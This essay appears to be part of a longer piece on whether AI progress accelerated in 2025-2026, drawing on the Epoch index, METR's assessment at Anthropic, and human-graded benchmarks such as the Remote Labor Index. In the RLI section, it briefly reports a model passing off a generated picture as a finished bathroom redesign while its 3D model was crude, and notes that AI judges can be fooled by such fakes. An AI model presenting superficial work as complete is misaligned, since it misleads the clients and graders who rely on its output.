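The error doesn't affect the acceleration that Anthropic reported on its own scale, because it raises the slopes before and after a break by the same factor. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's findings, gives slopes of 14.8 points a year before a break at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29.6 after it. Correcting the scale would make both slopes smaller, but the second would still be twice the first. The correction therefore helps to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models but doesn't rebut the claim that Anthropic's own models began improving faster.

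A harder problem for the conversion is that the two indices contain different tests. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and more agentic tasks (those that take many steps with tools), while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. The conversion assumes that the two indices are related for Mythos Preview as they were for older Claude models. If the new model improved mainly at coding, 161 overstates its general ability, and a score on Epoch's index would understate how much it had improved on software tasks. There is also little data for linking the scales. As hugobowne notes, Anthropic's internal dataset and the public one share few models and tests, and most benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

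Marcus's conclusion therefore holds for the frontier of general ability, but software skills could have improved faster than the average while the ECI stayed on trend. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the index and still be very capable in its own field.

### More involvement at the same pace

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam argues that AI's involvement in AI research has risen but the rate of progress has not. He is addressing reports from AI companies that their models do a growing share of the research behind the next models, which many people take as a sign that progress must be speeding up. He adds that OpenAI's chart of results on its own research tasks looks flat.

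According to Anthropic figures in Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a set of charts of AI trends, Claude led 1% of the company's AI research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request and a person approved the result. Over roughly the same months, the highest score among public models rose from 158.6, for GPT-5.4 Pro, to 167, which Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. That is a gain of about 8 points in half a year, compared with 7 on the steady trend line.

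This is a good reply to anyone who treats a model's involvement in research as a measure of speed. A company could hand a quarter of its research tasks to a model and gain little if those tasks weren't what limited progress. The reply is weaker against the claim that an acceleration is coming, because models take months to train and test. Research that Claude led in August could hardly have affected models released in the summer, so any effect would appear in releases from late 2026 onward.

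A straight line also doesn't show that AI assistance contributed nothing. If each gain takes more research than the last, progress at the frontier would slow without help, and growing assistance from AI might be just enough to keep it steady. Naam's argument counts against a visible acceleration in the released models, but it can't distinguish this possibility from one in which AI assistance had no effect.

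The OpenAI chart is perhaps stronger evidence because it covers research tasks directly. If models were rapidly becoming better researchers, their results on these tasks should improve. But one company's tasks are a narrow sample, and results on hard tasks can stay flat for some time before rising quickly, as at the bottom of an S-curve.

### The scores of autumn 2026

Epoch AI fitted its line to models up to June 2026 and then extended it, so the autumn releases are a proper test of it. It also gave a 90% interval for the next record-setting model, which it calculated by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and allowing for the usual scatter of models around the line.

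GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is consistent with the trend. It is 1.7 points above the line's value of 165.3 for 3 September, when OpenAI began to release the model, and within the interval of 162.0 to 170.8. The frontier hadn't moved for the previous twelve weeks, so a large step from Fable 5 to Astra was needed to keep to a steady trend.

The November result is harder to reconcile with a steady trend. Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 174. Starting from Astra's 167, a pace of 14 points a year gives only about 170 by mid-November, and the trend line gives 168, with an interval from 164.5 to 174. At face value, Fable 5.2 is 6 points above the trend line, nearly three times the largest miss among the earlier record-setters, and at the top of the interval.

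However, the 174 almost certainly comes from a newer edition of the index than Astra's 167. The 167 dates from September, and Epoch AI announced its move to a Bayesian method on 4 November. Epoch confirmed on 17 November that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on its index, but the figure of 174 comes from Globaia.

Judging by GPT-4's score, the editions may differ a good deal. Globaia puts the score at 122, compared with 125.8 in the edition with data to December 2025 and 126.2 in September 2026. A change of units can't explain the drop, because Epoch AI still fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Globaia's figure is right, the estimated gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has doubled from about 4 points to 8.

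Globaia dates its GPT-4 score of 122 to March 2023, but may instead have taken it from the second version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that June. Epoch's September edition scores that version at 121.9. In either case, anyone who computes a long-run slope from 122 to 174 and compares it with Epoch's older slopes could mistake a revision for acceleration.

Something similar could have happened at the top of the scale. The new method assumes that scores contain less noise near 0% and 100%, so the difference between 96% and 98% on a test counts for more than the difference between 50% and 52%. This matters most for the newest models, which score close to the maximum on many tests. If the new method had lengthened distances above GPT-5 by a fifth, a model exactly on trend at 170 in the old edition would appear at 174 in the new one. Epoch's description of the method doesn't show whether this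 happened. Ordinary updates also move the leading scores. In June, ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores as 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and by September they were 162.5 and 161.7.

The change of edition is probably not the whole explanation. Globaia mentions such revisions but still asks whether "the November jump" is a one-off. Fable 5.2 seems to stand out on the new scale too.

Every edition fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so the frontier's rise between them is always 17.7 points a year. In the new edition, the frontier rose from GPT-5's 150 to Fable 5.2's 174 in about 15 months, or 19 points a year. On this rough comparison, the pace has hardly changed since mid-2024.

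This comparison makes the case for steady progress look stronger than it is, though, because the earlier period includes the one-time jump to reasoning models. That jump was 4.7 points on the September values. Without it, the earlier pace was about 13.5 points a year, and the later pace is 1.4 times as fast. The difference is noticeable, but the later slope depends entirely on one new model, and Epoch's ordinary updates could move that model's score by a point or two.

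### What would count against the view

The next few record-setting models should show whether Fable 5.2 is an outlier. Testing this first requires refitting the trend line to the new edition's scores, so that all scores are on one scale. If the old line happened to carry over unchanged, it would reach about 175 by mid-May 2027. A best score near that level at that time would mean that Fable 5.2 had only reached its score ahead of the trend.

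A frontier score near 181 would point to a second level shift, with progress continuing at 14 points a year from Fable 5.2's score. There would then have been another jump after the 2024 speed-up, but the claim that the rate has been steady since 2024 could still hold. A score near 188 would mean the pace had doubled since November. That claim would then be false, because progress would have sped up twice, first in 2024 and again since November.

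A fair test of whether progress is steady also needs a slope fixed in advance, such as Epoch's 14 points a year. Adding Astra and Fable 5.2 to Epoch's 13 models, with their scores taken at face value, raises the slope from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year, and the line still fits reasonably well. Someone who refits the line after every release could therefore go on calling progress steady while the slope kept rising.

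Even if the frontier stayed on that line, that would show steady progress only for released models. The strongest evidence of a second speed-up includes models that Anthropic has not released.

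## The case that a second speed-up began in late 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence that progress sped up a second time, at least in one company. METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. An AI company can use its newest models for weeks or months before anyone outside can test them, but from August to October 2026 Anthropic let METR study unreleased models and much of the data it keeps on its own research.

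### What METR had access to

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi's review, which quotes METR at length, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores and AECI values for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and figures for how much AI agents had spent on them. Anthropic also shared how its training efficiency had changed over the years, how much computing power went to each area, how much code its teams wrote, and what staff said in internal surveys. METR's staff interviewed about 15 key employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration collected data for them, ran analyses and commented on the work.

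In return, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they do. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR had no direct financial reason to please Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the group is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

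### A slope 1.9 times as steep

METR's main estimate is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph in several ways, puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, so the scores rose roughly as much in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before it.

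The interval is wide. For an earlier pace of 15 points a year, it includes later paces from about 23 to about 43 points a year. But it clearly excludes a constant pace, which the comparisons of the public frontier before and after GPT-5 could not do.

Most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval accounts only for the scatter of the scores around two lines, and not for the chance that the index measures the wrong things or that the earlier period was a poor baseline.

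The team did not all agree, and the result went against their expectations. METR explains that research usually gets harder as it advances and that progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably need a large increase in something else. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and thinks most of it probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

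Anthropic's calculations from April make it less likely that METR picked October 2025 because it gave a large ratio. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled, to about 29 points a year, whether the break was placed at Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, or at Opus 4.5, released two months later. METR found almost the same slope half a year after Anthropic's calculations, with many more models to fit. If Mythos Preview had simply been a lucky result, the later slope should have fallen noticeably by then.

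### How Anthropic's own estimates changed

Anthropic publishes each major model with a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks. The cards' estimates of acceleration have varied during 2026, partly because the models in the calculation changed and partly because the estimates don't all measure the same thing.

In April, the Mythos Preview card compared two slopes of the AECI. The data behind it cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne. Data from other companies' models mainly help to place the tests on a common scale, but the slopes depend on the few Claude models that were Anthropic's best when they were released.

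The card for Opus 4.7, the next large release, offered little support for an acceleration. Anthropic drew a line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and this line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, but Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, so the Opus models taken alone continued the old trend. Because Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, it set no new record for the company and did not affect the slope ratio.

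By autumn the estimates were more consistent. The Opus 5.5 card, from September, reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi. The card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, put it at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said its own figure was higher because it had added newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

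As more public models came out, the ratio fell from about 1.9 in April to 1.7. A small fall would be expected if Mythos Preview had been partly a one-time jump. The unreleased models then brought the ratio back to 1.9. But a difference of 0.2 is small compared with the width of METR's interval, and Anthropic may also have changed the tests in between.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which need not equal the change in the AECI slope. If AI doubled the speed of research, progress in capabilities could still speed up by less than that, if each further gain took more research than the last. It could also speed up by more, if the company had sped up for other reasons as well.

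Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

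The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance, but companies attach safety commitments to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

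### Why the unreleased models matter

METR's data included three unreleased models from 2026, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. (There was also one from 2022, from the very start of the series.)

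Without the recent internal models, a single jump would explain the data fairly well, in which Anthropic gained several points at once with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace. Zvi, who thinks progress is accelerating, was always sceptical of this explanation but concedes that it was a valid reading of the public models.

A rough calculation shows why results from autumn models can be used to distinguish a step from a steeper slope, when results from spring models could not. The table below assumes an old pace of 15.3 points a year and gives Anthropic's distance above that trend in three cases. In the first column of results, Anthropic gains an extra 5.8 points once, in April 2026. In the second, its pace rises to 29 points a year in October 2025. In the third, it gains the same 5.8 points in April 2026 and then improves at 1.63 times the old pace.

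| Date | One step | Steeper slope | Step, then steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 13.7 | 10.6 |

The first two accounts differ by only about a point in April, which is within ordinary scatter, but by almost 8 points in October. A model that finished training in September or October is therefore far more useful for telling them apart than another from the spring.

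Anthropic's internal models were not always far ahead of its public ones. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 were only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same date on METR's graph, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. This lead is therefore not very important in itself, and it matters more that the internal series continues into October and keeps climbing.

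The recent slope would be too steep, though, if METR plotted older models at their release and the newest ones when training ended. With a typical delay of six weeks, a true pace of 26 points a year could look like 29, and a true ratio of 1.7 could look like 1.9. METR's graph includes early versions of some models, which suggests that METR paid attention to when each model first existed. But a reader who compares the internal models with older public ones should check the dates first.

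dprkay agrees that METR's data rule out a step alone, but found that a step combined with a steeper slope fits quite well. That is where the 1.63 in the table comes from. He also tried a version in which the slope changes ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, on the grounds that researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then to train the next one with its help. In that version the later slope is 1.69 times the earlier one.

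The estimated acceleration is about 1.9 times if the analyst doesn't allow for a jump, and between 1.6 and 1.7 times if they do. The second and third accounts in the table differ by only 3 points in October 2026, and dprkay describes the error bars as very big, so the existing data aren't enough to tell with any confidence which is right. Either version would still be a second speed-up, and both are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

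The answer also depends on which Claude models are included in the fit. The Mythos models belong to a larger family than the Opus models, and Anthropic was using both by the summer. dprkay's recent slope is 27 to 29 points a year for the Mythos line but 34.8 for the Opus line. They can't both continue for long, since Opus would soon overtake Mythos. He partly explains the difference by noting that Anthropic can now train Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models, a technique called distillation, so that they catch up. This would fit the Opus 4.7 result. If Opus was still near the old trend in spring and near the Mythos line by autumn, Anthropic could not sustain the pace of its climb in between.

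His own best guess is that Anthropic's progress recently reached about twice its old pace, after being closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. That would mean the pace has been rising continuously. He is quite unsure of this and acknowledges that the apparent bend could be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

### One company's speed-up or the frontier's

Even if Anthropic's pace doubled, the frontier's may not have. The best objection comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, where the blogger wrote after METR's report that each of the two leading companies seems to have sped up once. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's speed-up put it at the frontier.

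If the frontier itself had doubled its pace both times, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's bend may have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and have come about a year later.

nostalgebraist also points out that Anthropic's bend is visible in the ordinary ECI, without private tests or unreleased models. The September 2026 scores from Epoch AI bear this out. The table compares the pace up to August 2025 with the pace after it.

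| Models | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Opus 4.1, then to Fable 5 (June 2026) | 13 | 21 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI: o1-preview (September 2024) to GPT-5, then to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 16 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Best of any company: Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, then to Fable 5 | 18 | 15 | 0.8 |

Slopes between pairs of models are unreliable, as the comparison of o1-preview with o1 showed. If OpenAI's series started at o1, its ratio would be about 1.4. The frontier appears to slow down in the third row only because the earlier period includes the jump to reasoning models. Without that jump, the ratio would be about 1.1. Still, only Anthropic's ratio is as high as 1.7.

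Adding other companies' models to the calculation lowers the ratio because Anthropic was catching up. It started 5.6 points behind GPT-5 and had the best public model by June 2026, so its line rises more than the industry's over the same period.

This may mean that Anthropic was partly learning to do what OpenAI already could, which is presumably easier than doing it first, and that its pace will drop now that it has no one to catch up with. It may instead mean that the industry's earlier trend line is misleading, because OpenAI's one-time gain from reasoning models made the line steep enough to hide a real acceleration that came afterwards. The frontier data up to the summer of 2026 fit both explanations.

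The late-arrival theory fits the dates poorly, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the bend. It scored 11.8 ECI points higher than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024, a fast gain for eight months, but by August Anthropic's public models had gained less than 3 points more. If reasoning explains the later bend, the cause must have been much more reinforcement learning, rather than its first use. That is possible, and nostalgebraist does mention large-scale training, but outsiders can't check how much reinforcement learning Anthropic used, or when.

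METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes prefers an explanation that doesn't involve AI assistance at all, according to dprkay, but Anthropic redacted it.

OpenAI's steady pace counts against the idea that coding assistants caused the acceleration, since OpenAI's researchers have them too. This evidence would be stronger if outsiders could also see OpenAI's unreleased models. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that public models alone can make an acceleration look smaller than it is, and no comparable study of OpenAI's unreleased models exists.

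The same bend could also appear if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate may be too high. Epoch's index gives this some support, since it shows almost no progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.1. But a slow period would have to distort the baseline a great deal to explain the whole result. If the recent slope is 29 points a year, the normal earlier pace would have to have been about 22 points a year instead of 15 to bring the ratio of recent to earlier pace down to 1.3. METR's baseline covers 19 months, so six slow months could explain some of that difference but hardly all of it.

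The disagreement over whether one company or the whole frontier sped up should soon matter less, because Anthropic is no longer behind. If it keeps gaining 21 ECI points a year, the frontier must rise at least that fast. Starting from Globaia's score of 174 for Fable 5.2, the best score in mid-May 2027 would then be between 184 and 185. That is above the 181 that a second level shift would give and below the 188 that would mean a doubled pace. A score in that range would show that the frontier had sped up but not why, because nostalgebraist's theory also predicts that Anthropic's new pace will last.

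### The missing evidence

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the report the day it came out. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that a full account of what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, adding to the risks that worry METR. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress.

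Despite the redactions, METR could publish its AECI graph, including the internal models, so outsiders can fit other lines to the same points, as dprkay did. But they can't examine the tests behind the scores, and they can see little of the evidence on causes or on what might slow Anthropic down. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for such an important subject.

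Zvi takes METR to be implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the argument it could publish. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The private evidence persuaded most of a team that had expected something else, which is a good reason to take the conclusion seriously, though readers would learn more from seeing the evidence itself.

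Anthropic also supplied all the internal data while it was preparing to go public and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down. Evidence of very fast progress would help with both. There is no sign that Anthropic manipulated its scores, and METR had access to sample tasks and answers. But until another group can run the same tests on the same models, the 1.9 figure remains an independent analysis of Anthropic's own measurements.

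### What "well-specified" leaves out

METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a program or a language model can grade these tasks, unlike messy ones with no clear definition of success. METR says the AECI may overestimate the acceleration because it focuses on verifiable tasks, and METR is less sure what has happened on broader work.

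The error could also go the other way, since METR notes that the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than models' effects in real use. Model 2 may be an example. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in June, yet the company found it noticeably better for its own work. Anthropic intended Model 2 for internal use only, and Zvi guesses that the company did not give it the broad skills that the index rewards.

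Two publications since the report deal with the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of public models that METR staff published on 20 November, adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Rapid improvement does not settle whether progress is accelerating, since everyone in this dispute agrees that progress is rapid.

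On the same day, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real research, because benchmark builders choose tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed. He compared forecasts based on METR's time horizons with OpenAI's records of its own work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than forecast.

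Naam's evidence can't refute METR's result because little or none of it comes from Anthropic, which he says has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's. METR found that Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks rose faster, and Naam found that OpenAI's models improved slowly at real work. Both findings could be correct, even within a single company, if the second speed-up happened only on tasks whose answers a machine can check.

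## The case that only automatically checkable tasks have sped up

This could happen because reinforcement learning needs scores, and producing each one takes almost no effort for some kinds of work but an expert's time for others.

A company that wants to train a model to fix bugs can start with a bug that a programmer has already fixed in an open-source project. It gives the model the version of the code from just before the fix and asks for a repair. The model makes, say, 50 attempts. A computer runs the project's tests on each one and gives a reward of one if they all pass and zero if any fails, so nobody has to read the code. Public code contains so many fixed bugs that a single script can turn them into thousands of training tasks. Mathematics works in much the same way, because a program can compare an answer with the known one or check a proof written in a formal language.

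Now suppose the company wants the model to design advertisements. With 10,000 briefs and 50 attempts at each, there are 500,000 advertisements to score. A person who spent 20 minutes on each would need more than 80 working years. Scoring the same number of bug fixes with one-minute tests would take about 8,300 hours of computer time, which a thousand machines could finish in a day.

Automatic checking can't fully explain the speed-up in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have also explicitly targeted both fields, and it found no break in the trend on WeirdML V2, even though a program scores the code there too.

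A language model could in principle judge the advertisements, which would make nearly every task easy to score. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt at this on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test of real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and jewellery designs. The researchers adjusted an AI judge until its pass rate for older models roughly matched the human judges' 3.3%. But the AI judge passed far more of the newer models' work than human judges did: 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.33% for Claude Opus 4.8.

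In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and AI systems are still bad at operating 3D software. Training a model to please an AI judge would therefore probably teach it to produce more fakes. But the AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it might still provide a rough training signal.

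If scoring is the bottleneck, progress in software and mathematics should speed up first, and progress in work that people have to judge should speed up later or by less. The prediction is about changes in pace, so models could be bad at designing advertisements and still be improving at it faster than ever. A proper test needs scores for human-judged work from before and after a breakpoint, and few such series exist.

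### METR's comparison of domains in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined whether the fast growth of time horizons was limited to software. METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using scores that were mostly already public. The benchmarks covered science questions, contest mathematics, programming, computer use, video, a robot arm and Tesla's driving software.

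The estimates are rough. For benchmarks with only an overall published score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks. Many of the human completion times were guesses or came from very few people. For one set of mathematics problems, METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right.

On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On computer use, where a model uses websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

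Driving was the exception, with a horizon that doubled only about every 20 months. At that pace, a horizon grows 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold if it doubles every four months. Even so, METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

The comparison is good evidence that fast progress was not confined to software. It is much weaker evidence about whether fast progress was confined to automatically checkable tasks, because a program can mark nearly all of these benchmarks, including those unrelated to code. METR warns that reinforcement learning can easily raise benchmark scores, because running and marking the tasks usually takes few resources. It also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the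 data.

Tesla's self-driving system has a slow doubling time on a measure that depends on human judgment, since a person decides when to take over from the car. This is weak evidence about driving in general, and even weaker evidence about work such as design or law, because the figures describe a single company's system, which works very differently from a language model. METR thought that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead of Tesla. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that self-driving vehicles have now reached mass deployment, while robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings.

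METR published the comparison in July 2025, so it can't show whether any of these domains sped up later that year.

### Tasks rated by workers

A better test needs people to mark the work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) report preliminary results from a large MIT survey that does this. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves, and kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They turned each task into two concrete assignments containing all the necessary information, and gave each assignment to five models from a pool of more than 40.

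People with experience of the job then rated the work from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A rating of 7 meant the work was barely good enough to use without edits. The findings draw on more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks.

By this standard, leading models in the second quarter of 2024 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person three to four hours. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so on tasks that take a week. Mertens and colleagues estimate that task length doubled every 3.8 months, with a 90% interval from 2.9 to 4.6. This is about the same rate as METR estimates for software.

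However, the doubling time makes progress look more dramatic than it was, because success hardly depended on a task's length. When a task was ten times as long, the chance of success fell only from 60% to about 52%. A small improvement at every length therefore greatly increases the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On the study's overall slope, a model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks needs to reach only about 52% on them to succeed half the time on eight-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues got a slope about three and a half times as steep when they fitted Kwa and colleagues' software data, and on that slope the same doubling requires about 58%.

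Mertens and colleagues point out this problem and prefer to measure the success rate on tasks of a fixed length. For tasks of three to four hours, it rose from about 50% to about 65% over the period. That is a substantial gain, but it sounds much less startling than an increase in task length from an afternoon's work to a week's.

The horizon also depends heavily on the standard of success. If the work has to be of average quality (a rating of 8), the mid-2024 horizon drops from about three hours to nine minutes. If models have to succeed 80% of the time, the horizon never exceeds about five minutes during the study. Most of the tasks took people between 20 minutes and 10 hours, so the one-week figure depends on relatively little data.

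The study's results still fit broad progress better than narrow progress. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, across a sample that ranged from management to food preparation. Computing and mathematics jobs did not stand out, with models succeeding on 56% of tasks, compared with 63% in office and administrative support and 47% in law. If training on checkable problems had helped only with closely related work, computing would probably have been near the top. But these rates average over old and new models, so they can't show which occupations improved fastest. The tasks were also self-contained texts, with no files to edit or software to operate, so the study leaves out much of what coding models have recently learned to do.

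The study begins at about the time of the 2024 speed-up and ends just before the disputed one in late 2025, so it can't show a change of pace at either. It does show that human-rated work was improving quickly between the two.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers the later period. It consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, and the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. According to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a page from the test's co-developer, Scale Labs, three trained evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's, and a majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agree 94.4% of the time.

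The share of projects that the best model completes to this standard has risen very fast. The latest figures below come from a 10 November leaderboard reproduced in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The first date is the launch of the test, and the others are the models' release dates.

| Date | Selected record-setter | Projects completed | Successes per 100 failures |
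|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 4.3 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 19 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 27 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 70 |

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety describes this as a doubling every three months. That rate fits the past year, but two more doublings would take the score above 100%. Steady improvement in ability would also produce a rise like this at the bottom of an S-curve.

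The odds in the last column are a fairer measure. They rose 1.7-fold between October and February, 4.3-fold in the four months to June, and 3.7-fold in the five months to November. Taken at face value, these figures show a speed-up in early 2026 on work that can't be checked automatically.

There are two problems with taking these results at face value. The first increase, from 2.5% to 4.2%, is only four projects, from six to ten out of 240. The test conditions also changed before the second increase, to 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5 in a new harness that let the model operate more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. That budget was $150 per project, while Scale Labs gives a limit of $30 for the original tests. Some of the second increase must come from these changes, and rerunning Opus 4.6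 under the new conditions would show how much. The later rise from 15.8% to 41.3% is stronger evidence of better models, provided the conditions stayed the same.

The RLI therefore makes it hard to maintain that only checkable work is improving quickly. But the series begins in October 2025, so it has no earlier pace to compare with. Testing models from 2023 and 2024 wouldn't fix this, because nearly all would presumably score too close to zero to tell apart. Scale Labs also has evaluators compare pairs of AI results, and it converts their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. These ratings can place one model above another even if a client would reject the work of both. Rating older models in the current harness would produce a record of human-judged work that covers both disputed breakpoints.

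Models' successes on projects don't follow the order that checkability predicts. The early successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and finding data, and Welingelichte Kringen notes that programming projects still often fail. Freelance programming may be a poor test of the prediction, because a client who orders a web app also cares how it looks and feels, which the tests used in training don't cover.

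GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks that industry experts grade, would be a natural second series. But OpenAI now reports results on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives only the new model's gain over its predecessor, 6.2 percentage points. Without the scores, outsiders can't connect this gain to the older results or tell whether it is large for the time it took.

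Epoch AI has begun a third series, using work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In February 2026, a researcher there tried to hand some of his tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average on a larger collection of tasks. No one can calculate a pace of improvement from these two results, because the first trial counted whole tasks and the second gave credit for parts of them.

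Although humans grade these tests, the tasks still don't represent ordinary work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the RLI, GDPval and a similar test called APEX-Agents, and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelancer's brief comes with the right files and a clear idea of the finished product, whereas much of an employee's job is working out what needs to be done. AI could therefore improve quickly on the RLI but slowly on less clearly specified work. In that case, the speed-up would depend on whether a task is well specified, rather than whether it can be checked automatically.

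### Whether skills carry over

People who expect broad acceleration reply that it doesn't matter much which tasks a model is trained on. They argue that a model that learns to fix bugs also learns to plan, notice its own mistakes and keep going after a failure, and that these skills are useful for almost any long task.

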